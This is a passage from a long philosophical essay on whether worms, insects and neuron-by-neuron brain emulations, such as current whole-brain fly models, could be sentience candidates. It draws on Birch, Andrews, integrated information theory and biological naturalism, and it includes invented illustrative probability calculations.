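In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch argues that this mechanism is too direct to be evidence of sentience. He looks for the ability to represent a risk and an opportunity and weigh one against the other. A hermit crab needs a stronger shock to drive it out of a good shell than out of a poor one, so it must somehow represent the shell's value. A bee chooses a feeder from memory, before feeling the heat. The worm responds only to the smell, the sugar and its own hunger at that moment. Birch therefore calls worms an investigation priority. He does not think their nervous system is too small for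 sentience, and he would accept them as sentience candidates if further work showed that they met more of the criteria.

Birch's description simplifies the circuit. He writes that hunger probably inhibits threat detection through a single inhibitory synapse. But RIM has no synapse onto ASH, and its tyramine makes ASH more sensitive, so hunger works by removing that effect. Five hours without food also involves other pathways, which Ghosh and colleagues did not identify.

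Later work has enlarged the circuit. *Disexcitation in the ASH/RIM/ADL negative feedback circuit fine-tunes hyperosmotic sensation and avoidance*, from 2023, adds three more types of neuron to those the worm uses to avoid solutions that would dry it out. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, from 2026, shows that hunger also strengthens AWA's response to the food smell, and that a gut infection can cancel this effect. Still, none of these additions is a representation of food or danger, so Birch's conclusion holds after the correction.

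The evidence that worms live entirely in the present is less secure. Zalucki and colleagues describe worms that learned their way through a T-shaped maze to food and still took the correct turn after the experimenters removed the food cues, which suggests some memory for places. Klein and Barron base their argument for insect experience on an internal model of the body in space, and they exclude worms because they think worms lack such a model. Zalucki and colleagues reply that the maze result should commit Klein and Barron to the view that worms are conscious. That goes too far, since a worm could learn to turn left by touch without any map, but the result gives researchers something specific to test.

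### Does the circuit resemble unconscious parts of a human?

Zalucki and colleagues make a more sweeping case. They assume for the sake of argument that worms are sentient, then ask which neurons would have to produce the experience. They trace the trade-off between hunger and an unpleasant smell to a layered network of two sensory neurons and three interneurons. Similar networks exist in the human spinal cord, retina and primary visual cortex. The researchers hold that none of these is necessary or sufficient for experience, and conclude that a trade-off is no evidence of experience in a worm.

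The comparison with the spinal cord and the retina shows that a network of this type can work without anyone feeling anything. The visual cortex is a poor example, because blindsight suggests that people need it for normal visual experience. The argument also concerns only the five neurons that produce the behaviour. A worm has about 300, and if it feels anything, the feeling need not come from the five that control whether it crosses a barrier.

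Their final suggestion is that once scientists know the neural cause of a behaviour, they may not need experience to explain it. But the same reasoning would apply to people. Neurons cause a person to flinch from a hot pan, and a complete account of those neurons would not show that the burn didn't hurt.

### Which trade-offs count as evidence

In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) try to keep trade-offs as a marker of sentience by specifying which ones count. They list seven mechanisms that could produce such behaviour, four of which involve sentience. An animal might, for example, feel hunger and pain at once and act on the stronger feeling, or it might follow a fixed rule. Some parasitic wasps decide when to stop laying eggs in one place using little more than the number of hosts they have met there, which approximates the best choice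 without comparing options. Brown and Birch think that in the worm, one unconscious drive suppresses another.

They give more weight to a trade-off if the animal combines its sense of good and bad with a representation of the world, draws on several senses or on the past, and shows effects on attention and memory. They also look for a fast, central decision that takes over as the threat grows. They judge that the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and those of worms have none. In a follow-up to the bumblebee experiment, with only ten bees, the feeders were empty during the test. The bees still chose as before, so they were probably relying on memory.

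Even the better trade-offs are not strong evidence of sentience on their own. Researchers can compare conscious and unconscious vision in people, but Brown and Birch know of no comparable work showing whether people can make trade-offs unconsciously. Severe pain can also make it harder to weigh options. Brown and Birch suggest experiments that could separate the possible mechanisms behind trade-offs. For instance, if present pain draws more attention than remembered pain, bees might demand more sugar while sitting on a hot feeder than when choosing from memory.

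Brown and Birch defend narrowing the marker by arguing that the reason for using it always supported the narrower version. The theories on which insects might have experience require a brain that models its options, and direct competition between reflexes does not involve such a model. A sceptic may suspect that they narrowed the marker because worms passed the broader version. I find no sign that they chose the features specifically to exclude worms, and they leave open that worms might turn out to have those features.

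### Andrews's alternative

Kristin Andrews, one of the declaration's organisers, thinks the problem is with the marker method as a whole. In *All Animals are Conscious*, Andrews (2022) argues that the method almost guarantees a positive answer for any animal that researchers choose to study, even a sponge. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, which announces a later article, she sets out three ways to respond to the worm: accept that it is conscious, reject the markers it passes, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the third, arguing that scientists should assume that all animals are conscious and study what each one's consciousness is like. She thinks this research could lead to a secure theory, which reliable tests would require.

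Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* explains her reasons. Researchers keep finding new markers of consciousness, and when an unlikely animal shows one, they tend to give that marker less weight but keep it on the list. They have no agreed sign that an animal is *not* conscious. A worm's small number of neurons would count against it only if someone knew how many neurons consciousness needs.

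Philosophers disagree about whether a lack of markers is evidence that an animal isn't conscious. *Can a marker approach exclude?* puts Birch among those who think it is and Andrews among those who think it tells us nothing, and traces part of the disagreement to how each side finds its markers. Lacking markers that come from a theory of what consciousness requires is evidence against consciousness, but lacking markers based on likeness to humans may mean only that the animal is unlike us.

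Brown and Birch reply to this criticism that markers can improve. Researchers start with a rough test, find out why an animal passes it, and sharpen the test. On this view, the worm is a success for the method because it showed which detail mattered. Andrews's assumption also faces a practical objection. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) presents his categories as a way to decide what precautions to take, and an assumption that covers every animal doesn't help with that. Adopting the assumption to stimulate research also provides no evidence about worms. Andrews can fairly answer that "not conscious" is an assumption too, and that it has discouraged people from looking.

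### When the mechanism is known

Learning how the worm's circuit works can cancel the evidence from its behaviour without being evidence that the worm feels nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives worms a 5 per cent chance of being sentient and thinks a sentient animal is twice as likely as a non-sentient one to weigh hunger against danger. Seeing a worm do this raises her estimate to nearly 10 per cent. If she then learns that the circuit would produce the behaviour whether or not the worm felt anything, she should return to 5 per cent. She should go lower only if she thinks a sentient worm would probably have used a different circuit.

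The same thing could happen to the evidence for flies. In *What does sentience mean at the neural level?* (2026), the neurogeneticist Brembs gives the example of a male fly courting a female. As he courts her, dopamine builds up and suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so he persists despite danger. From outside, he seems to have weighed the risk and decided to stay. Brembs warns that as biologists explain more behaviours in this way, every criterion based on behaviour could be defined away, although the behaviour has not changed.

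The trade-off evidence for flies is particularly open to doubt. Hungry flies are slower to jump away from heat, and that result, unlike the bees' choice from memory, fits a worm-like mechanism in which hunger weakens an alarm signal. Now that researchers have the fly's connectome, they may soon be able to find out whether flies have such a mechanism. If they do, the case for fly sentience would have to rest more on trace conditioning, attention and brain structure.

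But a known mechanism can still be complex. The fly's central complex represents the direction the fly is facing. If researchers found that signals for hunger and danger were combined in circuits that also used such representations and memories of where food had been, they would have fully explained the trade-off and strengthened the case that flies are sentient.

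## Would an accurate copy of a sentient animal's brain be sentient?

Suppose researchers built a program that modelled every neuron in a fly's brain, with the right connections, strengths and chemistry, and that controlled a simulated body which did whatever a living fly would do in the same circumstances. It would learn to avoid a colour that came before a shock, even when there was a gap between the two. Nobody has built such a program, but imagining one separates the question of whether an accurate copy would be sentient from the question of how accurate current models are. Anyone who thinks that even a perfect copy would feel nothing does not need to answer the second question.

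### Birch's parity claim

Birch would treat such a program, or an emulated fish or mouse, as a sentience candidate, provided it showed the behavioural profile that made the animal a candidate. The emulation could move around a virtual environment or, in a robot body, a real one.

He grants that sentience may depend on events too small to affect behaviour, in which case the program could act exactly like a fly and feel nothing. But he thinks it a realistic possibility that recreating everything the behaviour requires also recreates sentience. He worries that scientists might welcome emulated brains as replacements for laboratory animals, and that if the emulations can suffer, unlimited experiments on them could cause suffering on a huge scale.

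Birch requires both a neuron-by-neuron copy and matching behaviour. Behaviour alone would be too weak, as Brunton's team showed when its worm brain walked in a fly's body. Birch and Andrews similarly argue, in an essay carried by YFile (2023), that even if a robot rat passed every test that a real rat passes, nobody could simply conclude that it was sentient. They allow that this inference might work for one kind of machine, a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain. A chatbot trained on human writing may describe pain because people do. An emulation's flinching is better evidence of a similar inner process, because the emulation would flinch as a result of working the way the animal works.

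Modellers lose this advantage if they adjust the connections until the simulated fly passes the tests for sentience, because its success is then partly their own doing. The parity claim has its full force only if the copied brain produces the behaviour without being tuned to do so.

Calling both an animal and its copy sentience candidates also doesn't imply that they are equally likely to be sentient. Birch discussed whether a simulated worm or fly would be as sentient as the original in an interview with 80,000 Hours. On several serious theories, the fly can have experiences but the program can't, and hardly anyone defends a theory with the opposite result. The animal is therefore more likely to be sentient than its copy, however accurate the copy is.

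### Why copying the function might be enough

The main support for the parity claim is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, illustrate it with the heart. Anything that pumps the blood is a heart, whether it is made of muscle or plastic. For a functionalist, pain is likewise whatever state results from damage, leads to flinching and avoidance, and interacts with other states such as fear or hunger. Computational functionalists add that the relevant roles are steps in information processing, which a computer could also carry out.

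Mathematics alone doesn't show that an accurate copy of a sentient animal's brain would be sentient, though people sometimes think it does. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a systematic procedure can, but whether a brain's activity amounts to a calculation is an empirical question. Chandaria and colleagues list what a functionalist has to add: that a computer could in principle simulate what the brain does, that it could do so on hardware people can build, and that the simulation would preserve the organisation on which mental states depend. Anyone who imagines a perfect fly program has already granted that the simulation is possible, so the remaining dispute is over what the simulation preserves.

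The best argument that an accurate copy of a brain preserves experience is the gradual replacement argument. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the best-known version in the 1990s. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists the argument among the reasons for thinking digital minds possible.

1. Surgeons replace one neuron in a conscious person's brain with an artificial part. The part receives the same signals as the old cell and sends the same signals at the same moments.
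2. The other neurons carry on as before, so the person behaves and talks as before.
3. The surgeons repeat this until no living neuron is left.
4. If experience is gone by the end, it either vanished when they replaced one particular neuron or faded along the way. It is hard to believe that a single cell could make all the difference. If experience faded, then at the halfway point there was an alert and rational person whose sensations were half gone and who sincerely insisted that they were vivid.
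5. Both outcomes are so strange, the argument concludes, that experience probably remained throughout.

The argument is a good deal weaker for a fly. Step 4 depends on how odd it would be for rational people to be so wrong about their own experience. A fly makes no reports about its experience and probably has no beliefs about it that could be wrong. If a fly's experience faded as chips replaced its neurons, nothing obviously absurd would follow. A functionalist can reply that whatever holds for people should hold for flies, but that requires the extra assumption that the two cases are similar enough.

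Another problem is that the surgery produces a physical network of chips rather than a software fly. Each chip replaces one neuron and passes signals to its neighbours, whereas a program on an ordinary computer has no separate device for each neuron. To extend the argument to the program, a functionalist needs a further argument that the physical arrangement makes no difference to sentience, and some opponents think it does make a difference.

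A common objection is that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives the usual examples: a simulated hurricane does not make the computer windy, and a simulated stomach does not digest food. The paper replies that whether the objection applies to a simulated brain depends on what consciousness consists of. If consciousness depends on a chemical or electromagnetic process, a simulated brain may lack it, as a simulated furnace lacks heat. If it depends on how parts of a system affect one another and carry information, calling the system a simulation does not show that anything is missing, since a simulated calculator really does add.

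### How fine must the copy be?

People who agree that sentience depends on function still disagree about how much of a brain's function a copy must reproduce. Philosophers call this the question of grain.

On some theories, sentience requires only large-scale features, such as a workspace that broadcasts information or a running model of the body in space. If so, a neuron-by-neuron emulation copies far more detail than it needs to. A much rougher model could be sentient if it had the right overall organisation, and so could a machine that copied no animal at all. Birch imagines a population of virtual agents, each about as complex as a fly, that evolve over thousands of generations and start to tend their wounds and make trade-offs between needs. He would treat them as candidates for sentience, because they have never encountered a real insect and so could not be mimicking one.

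**The activity of neurons.** Others think that experience depends on which neurons are active, when, and how they influence each other. A correct neuron-by-neuron emulation would barely meet this standard. A model with accurate wiring but neurons that respond too slowly or too uniformly would fail it, because it would not reproduce the activity.

Important processing can happen within a single neuron, as it does in the worm's RIA cell. If the fly has many such cells and experience depends on what happens inside them, a fly model will need to divide its neurons into compartments, as BAAIWorm does.

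Some philosophers and scientists think that even compartments would not be enough. *Minds, machines, and molecules* discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that sentience depends on the fine-grained activities of living things, including their scale and randomness. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Milinkovic and Aru hold that brain processes, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, are so closely coupled that changing activity at one scale alters the entire computation. Engineers design digital computers so that the levels do not interfere with one another. If Milinkovic and Aru are right, step 1 of the replacement argument fails, because no artificial part could do everything a neuron does for its neighbours without the neuron's chemistry.

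An accurate copy probably doesn't need to reproduce the brain's quantum effects. A few theorists have suggested that consciousness relies on these effects, which an ordinary computer might take impossibly long to simulate. But the mainstream view is that they disappear in a warm brain within about a ten-trillionth of a second, at least ten billion times too quickly to affect the activity of neurons.

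Birch's condition partly settles how much detail an emulation needs. The emulation must include whatever detail is necessary to produce the fly's behaviour, so if processes inside neurons matter for learning to link events separated in time, a model without them will fail the test. The condition cannot detect missing detail that matters for feeling but makes no difference to behaviour. Birch accepts this limitation and relies on precaution to cover it. But if an emulation could copy the behaviour exactly and still lack the feeling, behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling than the parity claim implies.

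### A perfect program on the wrong machine

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives the clearest reason to deny that a software fly could feel anything. Its defenders start from the premise that experience is informative and unified, and argue that anything that has experience must have a matching physical structure. They examine how the parts of a system, in its present state, constrain its possible past and future states. Φ (phi) measures how much of this causal structure is lost when the system is split in the way that disrupts it least. A heap of sand scores close to zero, because the grains do nothing together that they don't do separately.

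Chandaria and colleagues describe an example from Findlay and co-workers in which a network of four on/off units, connected in loops, has a Φ of about 391. A simple computer built from 117 units produces exactly the same sequence of outputs, but its Φ is less than 6. Two systems can therefore behave identically and still differ greatly in the quantity that, according to integrated information theory, matters for experience.

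The example alone does not show whether a faithful emulation would be sentient, because the 117-unit computer gets its outputs by a different method, and an emulation is meant to copy the method as well. But IIT's defenders apply the theory to the physical machine, not the program. An ordinary processor fetches one instruction after another, and its circuits influence one another in much the same simple way whether it is running a fly emulation or a spreadsheet. Even a flawless fly emulation would therefore leave the machine with almost no Φ.

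The best argument for this position is that physical causes do not depend on anyone's interpretation. A fly's neurons affect one another however anyone describes them, but voltages in a chip stand for a neuron's activity only because somebody has decided that they do. Functionalists answer that a program's states also cause one another, whatever an observer calls them.

Christof Koch is one of the best-known defenders of integrated information theory (IIT). Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*, an interview with him, describes him as deeply sceptical that people could ever upload their minds. The same reasoning applies to flies. Scientific American points out that IIT and global workspace theory, the two dominant theories of consciousness, have opposite implications for machines, so experiments on human brains that favoured one of them would also bear on whether the digital fly is sentient.

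Under IIT, whether an emulation is sentient could depend on its hardware. Neuromorphic chips use circuits that imitate neurons. If an engineer gave every fly neuron its own physical circuit and connected the circuits as the neurons are connected, the machine's causal structure could come close to the animal's. IIT does not require living tissue, so its defenders would have reason to accept that such a machine had similar experiences. Some neuromorphic chips lack this one-to-one match, however. Intel's Loihi chips, for example, save space by having many simulated neurons take turns on the same circuitry. A regulator who accepted IIT would have to ask how the chip was built, and could ignore how closely the model matched the fly.

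In another of the theory's published examples, a network of six on/off units scores 11,452, about 29 times as much as the four-unit network. Anyone who cannot believe that six switches have a rich inner life has reason to doubt the theory, and therefore also the argument that the digital fly has no inner life.

### Does a mind need a living body?

Anil Seth reaches a similar conclusion about present machines from the opposite premise. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, set out the theory behind this argument, which Seth calls the beast machine theory.

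An animal stays alive only if its temperature, energy supply and body chemistry remain within certain limits. Its brain cannot observe these directly and has to infer them from internal signals, much as it infers an object's shape from light. Seth proposes that feelings are how the animal experiences these inferences. In his view, hunger and pain help keep the body within these limits, and feelings are good or bad because things are going well or badly for the animal.

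This view challenges claims about sentience more than claims about consciousness in general. Sentience requires that something matters to the creature, and it is fair to ask what could matter to a program. Bennett and co-workers, whom Chandaria and colleagues also discuss, put the general idea as "death grounds meaning". A fly that fails to eat will die, but in the digital fly "hunger" is a number, and nothing happens to the computer when the simulated sugar runs out.

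A functionalist can reply that evolution gave feelings to living things because it could only act on living things. On this view, the need to stay alive explains why flies have feelings, but it isn't part of what feelings are. Also, if a perfect emulation includes the fly's metabolism, its hunger signals would have the same causes and effects as in the animal. Seth's supporters can object that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. Neither side can cite an experiment that supports its view.

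If a copied brain lacked only self-maintenance, engineers might be able to add it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* sketches a standard AI system that would be autopoietic, Maturana and Varela's term for systems that produce and maintain themselves. Schwitzgebel doubts that autopoiesis is necessary for consciousness. A computer that maintains its own parts still seems very different from a cell, but given his example, Seth's side should say how much self-maintenance, and of what kind, a creature needs in order to feel.

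Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. A fly emulation is about as brain-like as software gets, so even on his view it should be a better candidate for consciousness than a chatbot. People can also reject computational functionalism without accepting Seth's position. One example is a review of his article on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds. The reviewer already doubted computational functionalism, thought machine consciousness possible mostly for other reasons, and did not change their mind much after reading the article.

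### Do the markers mean the same thing in a machine?

Koch's commentary is one of 21 that the journal *Animal Sentience* had published on Birch's summary of his book, and Birch had not yet replied. Three others are relevant to copies, and they differ in how much they would change.

Lori Marino's *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient* makes the most sweeping objection. It argues that sentience evolved so that organisms could move around, avoid harm and find what benefits them, and that there is no way to get from computations to feelings. Marino says that even robots are not embodied in the relevant sense, and she warns against being fooled by objects designed to seem like us. That warning applies better to chatbots than to a digital fly, because the fly's wiring was not designed to charm people and a copy would inherit circuits that evolved for avoiding harm. Her central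 claim denies functionalism, which is enough for readers who already reject it. To show that the digital fly is not even a candidate for sentience, she would need to show that functionalism is not a realistic possibility.

Hansen and Olesen (2026), in *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience*, make a more modest point that weakens the parity claim more. Researchers identified the markers of sentience in living systems, where some of the marked behaviour helps the animal maintain itself. When a machine that does not maintain itself reproduces a marker, it is unclear whether the marker is as reliable. Someone with no view about whether life is necessary for feeling can accept this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of learning is four times as likely in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one. A person who thought there was a 10 per cent chance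 that flies are sentient would move to about 31 per cent on seeing this learning in a fly. If the learning were only one and a half times as likely in sentient software as in non-sentient software, seeing it in a copy of the fly's brain would move her from 10 per cent to only about 14, even though the copy had passed the same test.

Birch can reply that an emulation is more than a machine that passes tests, because someone who knows that the program copies the inner workings of a sentient animal has evidence beyond its behaviour. Whether that evidence makes up for the weaker markers depends on the question about grain and hardware, so Hansen and Olesen bring the argument back to functionalism, with behaviour counting for less as evidence.

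Brembs's commentary raises the worry that a marker stops counting as evidence of sentience once its mechanism is known. If this is true of an accurate copy, it is also true of the fly, because the two have the same circuits, even though the worry would seem to apply most to an emulation, where every circuit can be inspected. The objection therefore threatens the first premise of the argument about existing models, that the fly is a candidate for sentience, but gives no reason to treat the fly and its copy differently.

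### Is disagreement enough for a realistic possibility?

The disputes so far give four broad answers to what feeling depends on. Someone who cannot choose between them can roughly calculate what follows by weighting each answer by how likely she would think it if she knew that flies were sentient. The weights below are invented.

| What feeling depends on | Weight | Would a program that treats each neuron as a single unit have it, on an ordinary computer? |
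|---|---|---|
| Computation among neurons, or something coarser | 30% | Yes |
| Processes inside neurons | 15% | No, but a more detailed program would |
| Physical causal structure | 20% | No, but suitable hardware might |
| A living, self-maintaining body | 35% | No |

If flies are sentient, she should think there is a 30 per cent chance that the program is too. Using the earlier 20 per cent chance that flies are sentient, the program's overall chance is again 6 per cent. Modelling the insides of the neurons would raise it to 9 per cent, and also building the right hardware would raise it to 13 per cent. To get the original program below 1 per cent, she would have to cut the weight on computation to less than 5 per cent, and the science does not support that much confidence.

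The weights given to different views of sentience should be those of someone who knows that flies are sentient, because the reasons for believing this also affect how likely a copy is to be sentient. Anyone persuaded by Barron and Klein's argument for insect experience has already accepted that experience depends on a general kind of computation, which a perfect emulation would also perform. Another person might believe that flies have experiences because she thinks all living things feel, a reason that doesn't apply to a program. These two people could agree on how likely a fly is to be sentient but disagree widely about its copy.

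McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that biological and functional views both overestimate what the evidence shows, and that the only justified position is to admit that we do not know. Scientists have studied consciousness only in living beings with neurons, so their results cannot separate what the computation contributes from what being alive contributes. Kathinka Evers makes similar points in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, a commentary on Birch and Andrews. She thinks that they say too little about the change from carbon to silicon and about what justifies precaution when there is no evidence of sentience.

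McClelland's agnosticism leaves open whether the digital fly is sentient, but that is not enough to make it a sentience candidate in Birch's sense. Birch requires positive evidence. We have some for flies, but none of the same kind that sentience would carry over to a copy. Birch has to reply that the evidence may include a theory, provided that the theory is credible and implies that the evidence about the animal also applies to its copy. That standard is reasonable, though looser than the one he applies to crabs and bees.

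### Does the standard let in too much?

Nearly everyone agrees that people should not take excessive risks of causing pointless suffering. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues point out in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that the practical consequences depend on what counts as excessive. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) doubt that Birch has drawn a stable line. Some scientists interpret the evidence as showing that plants and bacteria are conscious. Birch dismisses this as speculation, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why the theory that places consciousness in the midbrain should not count as speculation too. They also point out that a chess program weighs losing a bishop against controlling the board, presumably without feeling anything about either.

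Their doubts apply more strongly to copies. If one credible theory is enough to make something a candidate for sentience, the outcome depends on who decides which theories are credible. Chandaria and colleagues found a similar problem with large language models. In their illustrative assessments, the credence that such a model is conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and how people divided their confidence among the theories mattered as much as how they interpreted the evidence. A standard based on the higher figures would make a lot of software a candidate.

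Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest, as a friendly amendment, a rule based on what researchers believe. A being might qualify if, say, more than 20 per cent of academics in the relevant fields gave it more than a 20 per cent chance of sentience. Nobody has polled these academics about an emulated fly. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* thought that digital minds were possible in principle, but a survey on that subject is likely to attract people who find them plausible, and someone who thinks digital minds are possible need not think that an emulated fly would have one. On the invented figures above, the emulation would fall short at 6 per cent, and so would the fly itself at exactly 20, because the rule requires more than 20.

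Unlike the general standard, the parity claim applies only to copies of animals that are already sentience candidates, because a copy can only inherit what the animal has. It therefore doesn't cover an emulated plant, or an emulated worm while the worm itself is only an investigation priority. If too many animals are counted as candidates, the error comes from the evidence about animals.

To be a sentience candidate, a system must also be understood well enough to guide precautions, and copies meet this requirement while chatbots do not. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of an all-powerful God, who would not be a sentience candidate because nobody has any idea what would harm God. Researchers know roughly what would harm a fly, and an accurate emulation would respond to simulated versions of the same things. Researchers could, for instance, avoid giving it shocks, or stop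 a run that left it in a state that a living fly works hard to escape.

Birch calls the worm an investigation priority, a category for beings whose status further research could plausibly change. Someone who finds all this too permissive might prefer to put the perfect emulation in that category too, but it is hard to say what research would change its status. The obvious experiment is to replace neurons in a person and ask what it feels like. If every replacement worked perfectly, the person would report that nothing had changed whether or not the feeling was still there, because the parts would produce the same words.

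## Do the present models have what makes flies candidates for sentience?

The parity claim covers a program that copies a fly neuron by neuron and behaves as a fly does. No existing program fits that description. The table below shows how far short three of them fall: the whole-brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, Eon's embodied fly of March 2026, and BAAIWorm, the most detailed worm model. Most of the eight features are markers that changed minds about insect sentience, and the rest are features that theories of experience rely on.

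"Wired but inactive" means that a model contains the cells and connections a living fly uses for something, but the cells are silent or the process that would use them is missing. For example, the whole-brain model includes the synapses that change when a fly learns about a smell, but keeps them all fixed (Asis 2026, *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*). The last column gives a source for each entry, in the order of the other columns.

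| Feature | Living fly | Whole-brain model | Eon's embodied fly | BAAIWorm | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptive input | Present | Absent; bitter taste only | Absent; bitter taste only | Absent; senses food | Gibbons and colleagues; Asis; Eon Systems; *The embodied brain* |
| Central complex and mushroom bodies | Present | Wired but inactive | Wired but inactive | Absent, as in living worms | Chittka and colleagues; Shiu and colleagues; Eon Systems; Zanichelli and colleagues |
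| Spontaneous activity | Present | Absent | Absent | Present in part, fitted to recordings | Minnick and colleagues; Shiu and colleagues; Eon Systems; National Biomedical Imaging Center |
| Learning | Present | Wired but inactive | Wired but inactive | Absent | Gibbons and colleagues; Asis; Eon Systems; Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Neuromodulation | Present | Wired but inactive | Wired but inactive | Absent | Brembs; Shiu and colleagues; Eon Systems; Zanichelli and colleagues |
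| Lasting internal states | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Chittka and colleagues; Shiu and colleagues; Eon Systems; Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Wound tending | Unclear; the good evidence is from bumblebees | Absent; antennal grooming only | Absent; antennal grooming only | Absent | Crump and colleagues; Shiu and colleagues; Eon Systems; Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Flexible trade-offs | Present in a simple form | Absent | Absent | Absent | Gibbons and colleagues; Shiu and colleagues; Eon Systems; Zanichelli and colleagues |

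### What is missing

The two fly models have the same marks in every row. Eon gave Shiu's network a body, which made it look much more like an animal but added none of the eight features. The only "present" mark for any model is BAAIWorm's, for activity that its makers tuned to match recordings. Even with better marks, BAAIWorm's resemblance to a worm would give little reason to think it sentient, because the worm itself is only an investigation priority.

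Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on several scales. The whole-brain model does well on the share of neurons included, but it belongs at the bottom of the plasticity scale, with models whose structure never changes, and is also at the bottom of the neuromodulation scale.

The whole-brain model comes closest to making a trade-off when it receives sugar and bitter signals together. Bitter input silences the feeding motor neuron MN9 even when the sugar signal is strong, and living flies likewise refuse strong sugar water when researchers activate their bitter-sensing neurons. But the model does not seem to compare the two tastes centrally. Enough sugar input to make MN9 fire 40 times a second activated 377 neurons, and enough bitter input to cut that rate to once a second activated only two of those 377. Shiu and colleagues conclude that the bitter signal acts on the cells just before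 the motor neurons. Brown and Birch would not count this, since they require an animal to weigh options that it represents.

Muñoz Arias reports behavior that looks more like a decision. When an object touched one antenna of the simulated male fly, the fly backed away in 27 of 32 runs. If it was also receiving a moderate command to walk forward, it stopped, and under a full command it barely slowed. A leg controller that received forward and backward signals at the same time would do the same, so the result doesn't show that an urge to walk outweighed a dislike of being touched. In the female network, the touch caused neither backing away nor stopping.

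### What walking and grooming prove

The more often networks with nothing relevant in common with a fly would walk just as well, the less a model's walking should raise anyone's estimate that it is sentient. The worm-brained fly that Brunton and colleagues built suggests that, with a trained decoder between brain and legs, such networks would walk well about as often as fly-like ones. If so, seeing the model walk should not change the estimate. This objection applies to both Eon's walking controllers and the trained network of Jin and colleagues, although the fly's wiring did improve the turning of Jin's network.

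Grooming is a little better as evidence that the model resembles a fly's brain. In Eon's fly, the copied wiring links the antennae's touch signals to aDN1, the descending neuron that triggers grooming. An unrelated brain would be unlikely to connect the right sensors to the right output without training. But the chain is short. Shiu and colleagues found only four other neurons in the model that could make aDN1 fire, two of them only weakly. So the grooming shows that the model has one small circuit roughly right, and nobody considers flies candidates for sentience because of that circuit.

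Escape is a better test because it looks like fear, but the take-off signal in Muñoz Arias's male network does not reliably indicate danger. The network reliably signalled a take-off when a dark disc loomed, and it also did so in 18 of 20 runs when a drum merely turned around the fly. Some versions with shuffled synapse counts signalled a take-off when there was no threat at all.

Replaying a simulated fly's commands with its senses switched off, as Minnick's team did, can reveal behaviour that only seems to respond to the world. Muñoz Arias ran this test on a simulated fly that searched for food by smell without a hand-written steering rule. With its senses working, the fly reached 5.0 of 32 food sources on average, more than a random walk would. The replay reached 4.4, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The fly had done well because its path happened to cover a lot of ground.

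### Reasons for caution

The case for caution starts with the second row of the table. Barron and Klein argue that insects have experiences because of what the central complex and the structures around it compute, and the whole-brain model contains those structures, cell by cell. If experience depends on the wiring of these regions, the model has more of that wiring than any earlier machine.

The regions are in the network, but they can have very little effect there. Minnick and colleagues stimulated each of 24 regions of their untrained brain-and-nerve-cord network separately. Stimulating seven of them had no effect on other regions, and three of those seven belong to the central complex. Inhibitory cells make 71 to 100 per cent of the synapses from these three regions to others, and inhibition has no effect in a silent network.

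That could mean that the models lack only a small ingredient. Minnick and colleagues cite a spiking model of one part of the central complex that reproduced the fly's heading signal over a wide range of settings, so the wiring there can produce this signal if something keeps it active. But random background input is evidently a poor substitute for the activity of a living brain. It helped the steering neurons in their own network, and at 2 to 10 pulses a second, looming objects still activated the escape neuron. However, the feeding response to sugar almost disappeared even at 2 pulses a second, and at 20 only one of the tested pathways still worked.

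A second reason for caution is that experience need not show in behaviour. A dreaming person lies still, and flies may dream too. Eon's program reads very few of the brain model's descending neurons, so most of what the network might do could never affect the body. If the simulated fly doesn't tend wounds or make trade-offs in a video, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks experience.

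However, this argument is weaker for a model than for an animal, because researchers can inspect every neuron in a model. When Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at 200 spikes a second, only 455 neurons in the model fired, fewer than four in a thousand. At 10 spikes a second, 45 did. Any hidden experience of sweetness would have to occur in a few hundred active cells while the rest of the simulated brain was inactive.

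The current fly models meet neither of Birch's conditions, a complete copy and matching behaviour. This could change quickly, since the models already include much of the relevant wiring.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Take the earlier figures of 0.2 for the chance that flies are sentient and 0.3 for the chance that, if they are, copying the neurons is enough. If both are true, suppose there is a 0.01 chance that Eon's fly copies enough. The chance that Eon's fly is sentient is then:

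0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700

Someone more impressed by the model might give it a 0.05 chance of copying enough:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.003, or about 1 in 330

The last factor, the model's fidelity, limits the result most. Someone certain that flies are sentient and that copying neurons is enough would still arrive at only 0.01, about 17 times the first result, whereas a perfect model would raise the first result 100-fold. Fidelity is also the only factor that would differ between Eon's fly and a better one, because the other two are the same for every fly model.

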